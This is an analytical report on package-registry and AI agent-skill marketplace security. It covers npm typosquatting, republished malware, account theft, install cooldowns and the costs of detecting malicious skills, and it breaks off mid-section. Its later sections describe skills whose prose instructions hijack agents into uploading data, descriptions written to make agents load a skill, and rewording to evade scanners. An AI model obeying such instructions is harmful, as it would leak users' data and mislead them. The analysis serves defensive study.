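Edit distance doesn't match how people mistype names. Typing `loadsh` instead of `lodash`, one of npm's most popular packages, is a single slip, but the distance is 2 because the "a" and the "d" are both in the wrong place. `js-sxa3` is only 1 away from the real package `js-sha3`, but hardly anybody would type an "x" for an "h". A registry that blocked every name at distance 1 from a real package would stop `js-sxa3` and allow `loadsh`.

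Blocking every new name within edit distance 2 of an existing one would catch `loadsh`, but npm has too many similar names for that. *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) counted 9,371 three-letter names on npm, of the 17,576 possible. Replacing one letter of a three-letter name gives 75 other names, and at that density about 40 of them already exist. Vaidya and colleagues also found 27,000 pairs of names with at least ten letters that differ by one character.

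npm chose a much narrower rule in December 2017. When somebody publishes a new package, npm removes the punctuation from its name and rejects it if the result matches an existing name that has been stripped in the same way. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* gives the example of `react-native`, which rules out `reactnative`, `react_native` and `react.native`. The rule would have stopped `crossenv`. It needs no judgement about anyone's intentions, and an honest author learns at once that the name is taken.

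The rule applies only to new packages, and npm could hardly have applied it to old ones. In 2020 `object-assign` had 17 million downloads a week and `object.assign` had 11 million, so removing either would have broken a lot of software.

npm suggests that authors who run into the rule publish under a scope, npm's term for a namespace. A user called ceejbot who can't have `json-stream` can publish `@ceejbot/json-stream` for free. Scopes give honest authors more room, and only the owner can publish under one. But an attacker can register a scope that resembles a trusted one, or drop the scope and publish `cicada-render` to catch people looking for `@cicada/render`. As with the official-looking namespaces on ClawHub, ownership protects the exact name and nothing close to it.

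### What name checks catch and what they block

Taylor's team built TypoGard, a tool that looks for package names people could type by mistake. It compares little-used packages with popular ones, those with at least 15,000 downloads a week, and looks for a doubled, missing or swapped letter, a neighbouring key or lookalike character, words in the wrong order, or an added version number. In *Defending Against Package Typosquatting*, the published version of the work, Taylor and colleagues report that it recognised 88.1% of 1,002 known typosquats. But 725 of these came from RubyGems, the Ruby registry, where it recognised 99.4%. For npm and PyPI together, the rate was only about 58%. Many of the names it missed, such as `bwffer-xor`, are ones few people would type by accident.

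The tool issued a warning on about one in 2,000 npm installs. That rate is tolerable for someone installing packages by hand, but with npm's traffic at the time, it would have produced about nine million warnings a week, many in automated builds where nobody would see them.

Using the same check as a ban would burden honest authors more. About 12,000 npm packages had names that matched one of the slips, while npm's security advisories had identified 259 typosquats. Taylor and colleagues accept that almost everything a name check flags will be innocent, because typosquats are so rare.

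A package can do harm without being malware. `loadsh`, for example, was an exact copy of an old version of `lodash`, and its publisher never updated it, so anyone who installed it got security holes that the real project had fixed. Sixty-three other packages depended on it, and the three maintainers who answered Taylor's email had all meant to use `lodash`. npm took over the name. According to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), `lodas`, `lodah` and `1odash` were also registered by December 2025, but they aren't necessarily malicious. Some developers register misspellings of their own package to keep attackers from using them, even though npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy forbids taking a name only to reserve it.

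Broader checks catch more confusing names but also flag many more harmless packages. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, looked for names that people could confuse for any reason, including similar meaning, and found that existing tools missed most of them. Their method also flagged 640,482 packages in which nobody had found malware, compared with 240 confirmed attacks on npm. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, examined 601 of the flagged packages and judged 77% harmless and the rest possible future attacks. If that holds for the whole set, a ban based on names would have blocked nearly half a million harmless packages.

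Jiang and colleagues then considered evidence besides the name, such as the package's documentation, maintainers and version history. The false-positive rate fell from 77% to 13%, and in three months analysts at a security company confirmed that 301 of the packages the method flagged were attacks. As with lookalike apps on Google Play, similarity is a better reason to review a package than to ban it.

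A name check can also flag a package before it contains any malware for a scanner to find. In 32 of the 240 confirmed attacks (13.3%), the attacker published the package under a suspicious name and added the malware at least five days later.

Misspelled names now account for little of the problem. Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype research* describes the security company Sonatype's analysis of more than 4,300 malicious packages, in which 9% relied on misspelling alone. The other publishers chose names that seemed to belong to a familiar family of tools. Skill marketplaces can expect the same, since a name such as `pdf-toolkit` sounds official without imitating anyone in particular.

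### The same malware under the next name

When a registry removes a malicious package, the attacker often releases another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, collected records of 23,425 malicious packages from ten software registries and described a four-step cycle in which the attacker changes a package, releases it, someone detects it, and the registry removes it. The attacker then changes it again.

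In one of their examples, an attacker published a malicious npm package on 9 August 2023. By 12 August researchers had linked six similar packages, and more followed between 17 and 19 August. The attacker released 15 packages in ten days.

Zhou's team compared each package with the next in its group. The name had changed in 98.92% of cases, as expected, because a registry won't accept a removed package again under its old name. The source code had changed in only 39.76%, and then by fewer than four lines on average. A registry that compared the code of new packages with the code of removed ones would therefore have recognised about 60% of these releases as exact repeats, and most of the others as near-copies. Once that check began to block their releases, attackers would presumably change more of the code, but that would take them more work.

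As with the republished Chrome extensions, these figures probably include some packages that never replaced anything, because Zhou and colleagues grouped packages by similar code and ordered them by release date.

Most of the releases had no more than one download, so each attempt gained the attacker almost nothing. But attempts took so little effort that removing packages quickly did not make the next one less worthwhile.

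npm was not always quick. Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, scanned more than a million packages and reported 339 as malicious:

| Registry | Reported | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 7 | 7 |
| npm | 41 | 19 |
| RubyGems | 291 | 252 |

The registries removed 278 packages in all, but npm took down fewer than half of those reported to it, partly because of disagreement about what counts as malicious. One package still under investigation, `rsa-compat`, collected details of the user's system and sent them to its maintainer's website, and npm had no policy distinguishing tracking users from stealing their data. Duan's team found that 20% of the malware it studied had stayed up for more than 400 days. In August 2019 none of the three registries claimed to check packages before publication, and all relied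 on outsiders to report malware.

The record since then is much better. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-day scan of new uploads to npm and PyPI that found 58 malicious packages nobody had reported, 38 of them on npm. The registries removed all 58. By July 2024, according to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, npm and Microsoft were scanning packages for known malware and running them to watch for suspicious behaviour.

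### 150,000 packages that stole nothing

In November 2025 Amazon announced that its security researchers had found more than 150,000 npm packages belonging to one coordinated campaign. The publishers wanted cryptocurrency from tea.xyz, a project that rewards open-source developers according to how much other software depends on their work. They used scripts to produce nearly empty packages, many of which listed one another as dependencies. Each package contained a small file linking it to the wallet that would receive the reward. The packages did not steal passwords. Other security companies had already found tens of thousands of them and traced the campaign back almost two years.

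It lasted that long partly because malware scanners had little to find. Users who installed one of the packages got useless code. The harm fell mainly on the registry, which lost names to junk, and on people searching it. Limiting how many packages a new account can publish would address this kind of abuse better than examining the packages.

The tea.xyz campaign also makes counts of malicious packages very hard to compare. It was more than six times the size of Zhou's collection, which covered ten registries and several years. If a security company found 10,000 other malicious packages in a year and added the tea.xyz packages to its count, that one campaign would make up 94% of the total. The next year would then look like a great improvement even if every other attacker carried on as before.

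Ordinary campaigns distort the counts in the same way, on a smaller scale. Ladisa and colleagues started with 2,071 malicious JavaScript samples from a public collection. After they kept only one version of each package, one package from each labelled campaign and one from each set with the same measured features, 102 were left. The larger number is useful for estimating how much malware users might run into, and the smaller one for estimating how many different attacks a scanner must recognise.

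### Stolen accounts and a worm

An attacker who steals the account behind a popular package reaches its existing users with the next update, while a typosquatter has to wait for someone to make a mistake. In July 2025 npm developers received emails that appeared to come from npm's support address. The link led to npnjs.com, a copy of the npm website whose address had an "n" in place of the "m" (Gooding, 2025, *npm Phishing Email Targets Developers with Typosquatted Domain*). The same month, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of `eslint-config-prettier`, a package that many JavaScript projects use to keep their code tidy.

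Two months later attackers automated the theft. Malware called Shai-Hulud searched each infected computer for access keys. If it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of the developer's other packages, which then infected the developers who installed them. Unlike GlassWorm on the editor marketplaces, it could spread without an operator. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in late November compromised several hundred more and copied the stolen secrets into more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories.

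Banning publishers makes no sense against this kind of attack, because the publishers are victims. npm has to remove the infected versions, revoke the stolen tokens and return the accounts to their owners faster than the worm spreads to new accounts.

In July 2024 npm required two-factor authentication only of the maintainers of its most popular packages, while PyPI had a blanket requirement. npm planned to extend its rule to all packages with a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

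GitHub announced stricter rules a week after the first wave. New publishing tokens now expire after seven days by default and 90 at most. In December 2025 GitHub cancelled all of npm's "classic" tokens, many of which had never expired. It also began moving developers from one-time codes to security keys, and encouraged projects to publish from their automated builds with trusted publishing, which PyPI also offers. npm has since added staged publishing, which holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.

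Attackers have kept breaking into maintainers' accounts. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of `axios`, a widely used tool for making web requests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) notes in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that `axios` had already used trusted publishing for earlier releases. That didn't stop the attacker, who controlled the account and could publish without the automated build.

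Other attackers have published through a project's own automated build. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Santos-Grueiro's census covers npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. It includes only packages that had published several clean versions before the attack, which excludes most spam and typosquats. The census contains 1,654 attacked packages but only 33 incidents, an average of 50 packages each. Because of worms, one successful theft can now compromise dozens of packages.

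### Installers that wait

Even if nobody can reliably stop a thief from publishing, users can avoid being the first to install what the thief publishes by waiting before they install new releases. PyPI recommends these waiting periods, called cooldowns. The update tool Renovate has offered them since 2019. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption* (2026) lists Dependabot, npm itself and the installers pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv among the tools that added them in 2025 and 2026.

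Santos-Grueiro measured how much this would have helped by reconstructing 12 attacks that used stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. The attackers released 41 malicious versions of 15 packages. Half of the versions were removed within 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted longer than two and a half days.

pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, also offers a different check. It looks at the records that show how a release was made, such as a signed statement from the project's automated build. If a new version has weaker evidence than an earlier one, pnpm refuses to install it, since a thief uploading from a laptop usually can't supply that statement. The two approaches would have done very differently against the 41 versions:

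| Rule in the installer | Malicious versions kept out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse weaker evidence | 17 | Blocks installs of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones |
| Wait one day | 36 | New versions arrive a day late |
| Wait seven days | 40 | New versions arrive a week late |
| Wait one day and refuse weaker evidence | 41 | Both of the first two costs |

The evidence check did poorly because most of the packages had never published any evidence, so there was no earlier evidence to compare a malicious version with. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 refused versions past the check by adding evidence of their own.

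Most of the false alarms that pnpm's check raised on popular packages came from a single legitimate release. In 2023 the maintainers of `semver`, which has about a billion downloads a week, fixed a security hole and then published the same fix by hand for people on an older version. This second release had no signed statement, so pnpm treats it as a possible takeover. This blocked a security fix, and 994 of the public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the check had made an exception for that release.

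Microsoft's two-hour wait for VS Code extensions would have ended while more than half of these malicious versions were still available. Going by the known removal times, Dependabot's three-day wait would have kept out as many of them as a week-long one.

pnpm now waits one day by default before installing a new version, but it accepts a younger one if no older version fits the request. The default therefore doesn't protect against a brand-new typosquat, since every version of it is young. If users set the waiting period themselves, recent versions of pnpm apply it strictly and refuse the package until it is old enough. A strict wait would also have hindered the attacker who released 15 packages in ten days, provided that npm removed each one within the waiting period.

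These results come from attacks that people noticed quickly, mostly because the packages were popular. Four of the eight attacks that Vaidya and colleagues studied took more than a week to discover. In one, in 2018, an attacker offered to help the tired maintainer of the `event-stream` package and gained the right to publish it. The attacker added a harmless dependency and put malware in it a few weeks later. The malware stole cryptocurrency, but it activated only when developers built one wallet app, so everyone else who installed it saw nothing wrong. Nobody discovered it for 46 days, so a seven-day wait would have ended more than five weeks too early.

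## Reviewing skills written in natural language

A waiting period like pnpm's would protect skill users only if somebody recognised the malicious skills during the wait. On npm and PyPI, that usually means finding code that a legitimate package would have no reason to contain. A malicious skill, however, can do harm through ordinary sentences that a legitimate skill may also need.

### The same instruction in two skills

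The instruction "upload this folder to the team's server" is the purpose of a skill for publishing a website, but in a skill for summarising spreadsheets it is probably theft. To be certain, a reviewer would have to find out whose server it is. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of a dozen scanner configurations that malice in a skill usually lies in this relationship between the advertised task and the requested actions. A rule that looks for one suspicious line can't identify malice of this kind.

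On ClawHub, a sensitive action by itself reveals little about whether a skill is malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) contains the scan results behind OpenClaw's June figures. About four in five of the 67,453 skills mentioned operations on sensitive data or something close to it. SkillSpector, the NVIDIA scanner, warned of possible data theft in 1,196 skills that ClawHub rated clean and in only 996 that it rated suspicious. One clean skill, which uses the login from a desktop app to copy the user's meeting notes into local files, got a risk score of 100. Both the clean rating and the risk score are reasonable, because the skill has a lot of access and its description discloses it.

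A harmful instruction, such as one to send data over the network, can also be worded in countless ways, and the agent will understand most of them. This makes it harder to scan for than code that does the same thing, which has to call a function that a scanner can look for.

A reviewer may not have the harmful text, because some skills fetch their instructions from a web page each time they run. Koc and colleagues cite an older study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could use their own servers to change what a skill did after Amazon had approved it. A marketplace could save the fetched text at review and compare it with what the page returns later, but the server can send different responses to reviewers and users, as Joker's did.

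### Recognising a skill that has come back

When staff remove a skill, they can keep a copy and compare new uploads with it. The simplest way is to compare the files' hashes, or fingerprints, but this can fail even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *SkillCenter* (2026) collected a large library of skills that included 41 copies, from 35 repositories, of Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files. All 41 had the same body but different hashes, because people had renamed the skill, translated its description or changed the header in other ways.

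A marketplace could hash a skill's body without its header, and hash each script separately. This would link the 41 copies with very little computation, but changing one word in the body would defeat it.

A more forgiving method measures how many word sequences two texts have in common:

Jaccard similarity = sequences found in both texts ÷ sequences found in at least one.

Suppose a removed skill contained the instruction "Upload the finished report to the backup server before you reply", and a new skill contains "Upload the finished summary to the backup server before you reply". Each instruction has ten pairs of neighbouring words, starting with "upload the" and "the finished". Replacing "report" changes two of the pairs, so the texts share eight. Together they contain 12 different pairs, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

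Suppose a language model rewrites the instruction as "Once the document is ready, save a copy to our archive host and then answer the user". The rewrite shares no word pair with the original, so the similarity is 0, although an agent would do much the same thing with either version.

Overlap also doesn't show which of two similar skills is malicious. If a marketplace had blocked everything resembling the repackaged PowerPoint skill from Liu's study, it would have blocked the legitimate original too.

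In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested methods that should cope better with rewriting. They assembled 300 pairs of skills, of which half were copies and half were unrelated. The copies came from GitHub forks and the team's own edits. In 57 pairs the changes were heavy, such as removing the code or having a language model paraphrase the whole text.

The team compared three methods. MinHash is a quick way to estimate Jaccard similarity. TF-IDF compares the words that two texts use, regardless of order, and gives rare words more weight. The team's own tool, SkillReuse, compares the header, prose and code separately and combines the results with the TF-IDF score.

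| Method | Renamed copies found (of 25) | Heavily rewritten copies found (of 57) | False matches (of 150 unrelated pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 100% | 19% | 4 |
| TF-IDF | 100% | 67% | 15 |
| SkillReuse | 100% | 81% | 7 |

On a larger set with harder pairs, SkillReuse found about 75% of the heavily rewritten copies. None of the pairs consisted of a removed malicious skill and its resubmitted copy. An attacker who knew about the comparison would keep rewriting a skill until the comparison missed it, so detection rates would probably be lower for malicious resubmissions.

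A marketplace could also compare skills by meaning, using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, as SimExt did for Chrome extensions. This should work best on reworded copies, but it also matches skills that are only loosely related. *Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of listings for Claude, found that embeddings of names and descriptions don't reliably separate such skills from true duplicates.

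False matches matter more as the number of comparisons grows. If a marketplace compares each of 500 new skills a day with 1,000 removed ones, it makes 500,000 comparisons a day. Even one false match per thousand comparisons would produce 500 false matches a day.

Copying is also normal among honest authors. Zhu and colleagues ran SkillReuse on 137,470 skills from SkillsMP and found that two-thirds had at least one near-copy. In 95% of the matching pairs, the skills had different authors. SkillReuse found 81,427 redundant skills, compared with 20,016 found by exact hashing. But it put 61,651 skills, nearly half of the collection, into a single group. These can hardly all be copies of one skill, so SkillReuse presumably linked unrelated skills through chains of partial resemblance.

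Shared infrastructure is more promising because a language model can reword every sentence in a skill, but stolen passwords still have to be sent somewhere. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, call shared infrastructure the most reliable signal at scale. They found five groups, 19 skills in all, in which apparently unrelated authors used the same live server. They had to exclude placeholder addresses such as example.com, which appear in many honest tutorials.

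Matching wallets and download addresses works the same way, as does matching publisher accounts until the attacker opens a new one. Rewriting a skill is not enough to evade these checks, but an attacker can also change the server, as the publisher of ClawHub's TradingView assistants did. Nobody appears to have measured what share of returning skills a server check would catch.

Text comparison is still worth running because many attackers don't rewrite anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a skill republished under a new name or author as a separate case, so their 76 hand-checked skills may include copies that a simple comparison would have linked.

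### What the detectors catch

Matching only helps with skills that somebody has already identified. To find new ones, researchers have built detectors meant to determine what a skill does.

*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for reviewing skills. The method first lists the sensitive operations in a skill, such as reading files or sending data, using fixed rules for code and a language model for prose. It then links operations that handle the same data, such as reading a password file and later uploading a bundle that contains it. Finally, it uses rules and a language model to decide whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

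In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones, so 95% of its flags were correct. Without the language model in the final step, false alarms rose from five to 49, because rules could identify risky operations but not which ones were justified.

The team then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries, and MalSkills flagged 620. Two researchers examined each one, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed that 400 (65%) were malicious. The rate was much higher on ClawHub (230 of 252) than on Skills Directory (25 of 97). Many of the false alarms were legitimate skills that install something from a remote address, where a reviewer has to inspect what is downloaded. Of the 400, 262 came from three registries that already ran security checks, including ClawHub and skills.sh. Nobody examined the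 149,488 skills that MalSkills didn't flag, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

Etteib's team designed its detector to use little compute. It relies on attention, the weights inside a language model that determine how strongly each part of a text influences what the model does next. The team reasoned that an instruction can hijack an agent only if the agent's model attends to it. A very small model reads the whole skill, the detector keeps the five passages with the most attention, and a larger model judges only those passages.

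The team scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh for about $34. Having the larger model read every skill in full would have cost about $76. Two reviewers then examined 359 flagged skills:

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive security tools, harmful or not depending on use | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The published precision of 83% (131 of 158) leaves out the security tools and the disputed cases. The reviewers confirmed 36% of all 359 flagged skills as malicious. The two reviewers, who both had security experience, couldn't agree on a third of the skills.

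Reading less text seems to have helped the detector. It found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the larger model found 81 when it read each skill in full, perhaps because pages of harmless documentation buried the harmful part. Neither number measures recall, since the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged. In a laboratory test with planted instructions, the detector caught 11 of 21 and raised no false alarms.

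These results can change completely depending on which skills are tested. MalSkillBench includes 703 real malicious skills, and two accounts published 569 of them. Of the 703, 607 used a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did. To cover other kinds of attack, Guo and colleagues had a language model write more malicious skills and kept the 3,214 that passed a check in a sandbox. They added 27 samples from scanners' test files and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they presumed harmless.

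| Scanner | Caught, of all 3,944 malicious skills | Caught, of the 703 real ones | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22% | 88% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29% | 77% | 82 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87% | 74% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 93% | 98% | 1,465 |

VirusTotal appears to do very well on the real malicious skills because most of them delivered known malware by the same method. If attackers switched to other methods, its recall could fall towards 22%. Its count of four false alarms is also misleadingly low, because the 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

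Attacks written only in prose were the hardest to catch. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks carried by code and 75% of those carried by instructions, but only 36% of skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. ClawHub's `money-radar`, which steered users to commission links, was close to this last type and was one of the five skills Unit 42 found unblocked. But prose attacks are also less reliable for the attacker. About 76% of the generated prose attacks passed the sandbox check, compared with 95% of the code attacks.

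A small language model can be enough for a detector. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built around a small model that can run on a company's own computers, so private skills never have to leave them. Fixed rules collect the suspicious passages. The model then works out from the SKILL.md what the skill should need to do and judges whether the passages fit that purpose.

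SkillLite's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on SkillTrustBench. It was 0.807 on a mix of 157 malicious skills from Liu's team and 299 harmless ones, because SkillLite missed about a quarter of the malicious skills. In each test, SkillLite wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless skills and took 19 to 29 seconds per skill.

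Running a skill also helps separate harmless skills from malicious ones. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills in November. Cisco's scanner, without its language model, caught 73 of the malicious skills but flagged 33 of the harmless ones. The team then built a system in which an agent tries the skill in a sandbox that blocks and records dangerous actions. Language models weigh this record together with the skill's text and the findings of fixed rules. This system caught 68 of the malicious skills and flagged five of the harmless ones. When the models had only the skill's text, they caught 54 and flagged 21.

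Sixty harmless skills are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Even if the system had flagged none of them, its true rate could plausibly have been as high as 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless skills with none flagged.

Scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. In ClawHub's data, any two of the three main scanners (VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules) agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. ClawHub would have acted on 468 skills if it had required flags from all three scanners, and on 35,600, more than half of the marketplace, if it had required only one. *Context Matters* reports the same pattern on skills.sh, where five scanners examined 27,111 skills and only 33 were flagged by all five.

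Some of this disagreement is useful, because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub ultimately judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills judged suspicious, mostly for having too much access or not disclosing it. But a language model produced nearly all of those final judgements, so the data can't show which scanner was right.

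### Skills from unfamiliar sources

A marketplace needs a detector that keeps working as attackers and honest authors change how they write. Nobody seems to have published a test of one skill detector over time like the one Rosenzweig and colleagues ran for Chrome extensions.

The closest evidence is a test on skills from unfamiliar sources. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections into 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills for *MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate project from MalSkillBench. They trained simple text classifiers, which learn the words typical of each group. When they split the skills at random, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. When they tested on three whole collections left out of training, it still caught 96% of the malicious skills but flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones (62%).

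The classifiers had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar writing as malicious. A marketplace that used one would wrongly flag honest newcomers first, particularly those who write in an unusual style or another language.

Ready-made scanners had the opposite problem and missed nearly all the malicious skills. On the same held-back skills, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious ones and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, caught none. Both read only the main instruction file in this test, so they would probably do better on complete skills.

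Labels can also conflict. The team excluded 34 skills that one collection listed as malicious and another as harmless. Several research teams have also shown that skill authors who try to evade current scanners, including those built on language models, can often succeed.

### When malicious skills are rare

Most of these tests use collections in which a third to two-thirds of the skills are malicious. On ClawHub in June, the share was about three in 1,000. At the same error rates, more of the skills flagged there would be harmless.

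Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, 300 of them malicious. A detector with 90% recall finds 270 of the malicious skills. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 99,700 harmless skills, it raises 997 false alarms. Of its 1,267 flags, 270 are correct, so its precision is 21%. The same detector would have 99% precision in a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills.

| Harmless skills wrongly flagged | False alarms | Malicious skills found | Precision |
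|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,985 | 270 | 5% |
| 1% | 997 | 270 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 270 | 73% |

The false-alarm rate in the first row is close to SkillLite's. If a marketplace removed everything such a detector flagged, it would remove about 18 honest skills for every malicious one. For a detector that finds half of the malicious skills, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises precision from 5% to 73%, while doubling recall would at most double precision.

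False alarms may be rarer in a real marketplace than in a test. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its 200-skill test. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the seven registries, but it raised 220. The harmless skills in the test were presumably harder to classify than average. The malicious skills may also differ from those in the test, so the 92% recall may not hold in a marketplace either.

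### What it costs to check the flags

Suppose two people check each flagged skill, as in the MalSkills study, and each takes 15 minutes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, checking the 1,267 flagged skills would take about 630 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost about $32,000, or $117 for each malicious skill found. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the cost would be about $131,000, or $487 for each malicious skill found. Nearly all of this is for human time, since Etteib's team paid only about $34 to scan a larger collection.

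This would be one-time work for skills already in the marketplace, but new skills and updates would add more every day. If 1,000 arrive each day and the same share are malicious, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 13 flags, or a little over six hours of combined work for the two reviewers. A detector with a 5% rate produces about 53 flags and 26 hours of work, which is more than three full-time jobs every day of the week.

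A large marketplace could handle the first workload, but not a check of every skill that looks odd. ClawHub's automatic review rated 25,504 skills suspicious, and one person spending 15 minutes on each would need about three and a half years.

Disagreements between reviewers add to the review hours. If a third of the flagged skills need a third opinion, as Etteib's disputed cases would, the hours rise by about a sixth. Some disputes would remain, because reviewers disagree about what counts as harm as well as about the facts. For example, one skill on ClawHub openly promotes ways for a browser to get past websites' bot checks. Its user isn't a victim, but ClawHub rated it malicious because it is made for abuse.

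### Descriptions that attract the agent

Typosquatting tricks people, but with skills the agent often chooses which one to load, based on the descriptions. A publisher could write a description broad enough that the agent loads the skill for tasks the user expected another skill to handle.

This closely resembles typosquatting, since the attacker exploits how the victim chooses. It is more dangerous when the agent searches a marketplace itself, because a person may never look at the choice. Names won't help the agent much, since *Agent Skills* found that 46% of listings shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

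Three papers contain evidence of related kinds of steering. Koc and colleagues cite a study of Alexa in which predictable speech-recognition errors could send users to an attacker's skill instead of the one they asked for. Truong-Le and colleagues describe an attack in which a skill leads coding agents to recommend software packages chosen by the attacker. Etteib and colleagues cite attacks that work through a skill's name and description alone. None of the three papers shows how often a misleading description wins over an honest one, so the size of the problem is unclear.

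A skill with a greedy description can have a unique name and contain only true sentences, so a name check won't detect it. A marketplace could test for one by installing the new skill beside popular ones, giving an agent a list of ordinary requests and counting how often the agent loads the new skill for tasks outside the skill's purpose. Honest authors also write broad descriptions to attract users, so a high count would be a reason to ask for a narrower description before treating the skill as an attack.

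## What coming back costs under different rules

Detectors miss some malicious skills, and an attacker can keep submitting new versions until one passes. This is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more from the occasional success than they lose from all the failures, and when accounts are free, they lose very little by failing. Researchers worked out how free accounts affect trust more than twenty years before the first skill marketplace.

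### Why free names make newcomers less trusted

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which many players meet at random in pairs, round after round. Each player can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

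If nobody can change names, players can punish a cheater in the next round. The cheater gains 1 now but loses 2 later, and so ends up worse off. If players can change names freely, a cheater can drop the old name and come back as a newcomer everybody trusts.

The remedy is to treat newcomers worse than established players, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". When the two meet, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. A player who changes names has to pay dues again, which is enough to deter cheating. But genuine newcomers pay as well, although they have done nothing wrong. The group loses a share of what full cooperation would bring:

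share lost = α ÷ (2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round.

The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round, and 11% if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do substantially better while names are free and a few players are malicious or make mistakes. Charging dues only after somebody cheats doesn't help much, because in a large group someone has nearly always cheated.

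Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines a related problem, in which one participant poses as many. Without a central authority to confirm that each identity belongs to someone different, an attacker can pass off several identities as separate participants, except under unrealistic conditions. Requiring each identity to perform a demanding task helps only if they all do it at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can complete it for one identity and reuse the same resources for the next.

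A waiting period is an even weaker test, because waiting with a thousand accounts is as easy as waiting with one. A user-posted publishing guide on ClawHub lists an error message for GitHub accounts less than 14 days old. The minimum in February was 7 days.

A marketplace can act as the central authority that checks identities, but ClawHub largely leaves this to GitHub. Douceur warned that people who build a system that relies on someone else's identity check should remember this reliance, because a change to the check can undermine the system.

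Sign-up checks can also be very cheap to pass. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that getting a fake account past a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the US and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply.

### What one attempt is worth

A simple formula shows when an attacker has reason to come back:

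expected gain per attempt = chance of passing × installs per hour × hours live × value per install − cost of a variant − share of an account.

A hypothetical attacker steals passwords through skills, and one attempt in 100 passes review. A skill that passes gets five installs an hour, roughly the rate of ClawHub's `clawdhub1`, which collected nearly 100 in about a day. It stays up for 96 hours, and each install is worth $1 to the attacker on average. The $1 is a guess, because many installs come from bots or from people with nothing worth stealing.

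Each new variant costs the attacker 50 cents. An account costs $1, including an allowance for failed sign-ups, and lasts ten attempts before the marketplace bans it, which adds 10 cents per attempt. The expected income per attempt is 1% × 5 × 96 × $1 = $4.80, so the attacker gains $4.20 after costs of 60 cents.

In 99 attempts out of 100, the attacker simply loses 60 cents, so it takes many attempts to make money. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

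1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance that a single attempt passes. With p = 1% and n = 300, the result is 95%. Three hundred attempts cost this attacker $180 and bring in $1,440 on average.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of getting through. If all 300 variants come from one template, a scanner that recognises the template may block every one. But attackers can learn from rejections, as those behind Joker did on Google Play, and their later attempts may succeed more than 1% of the time.

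### The same attacker under five rules

Suppose the marketplace adopts one of these rules and everything else stays the same:

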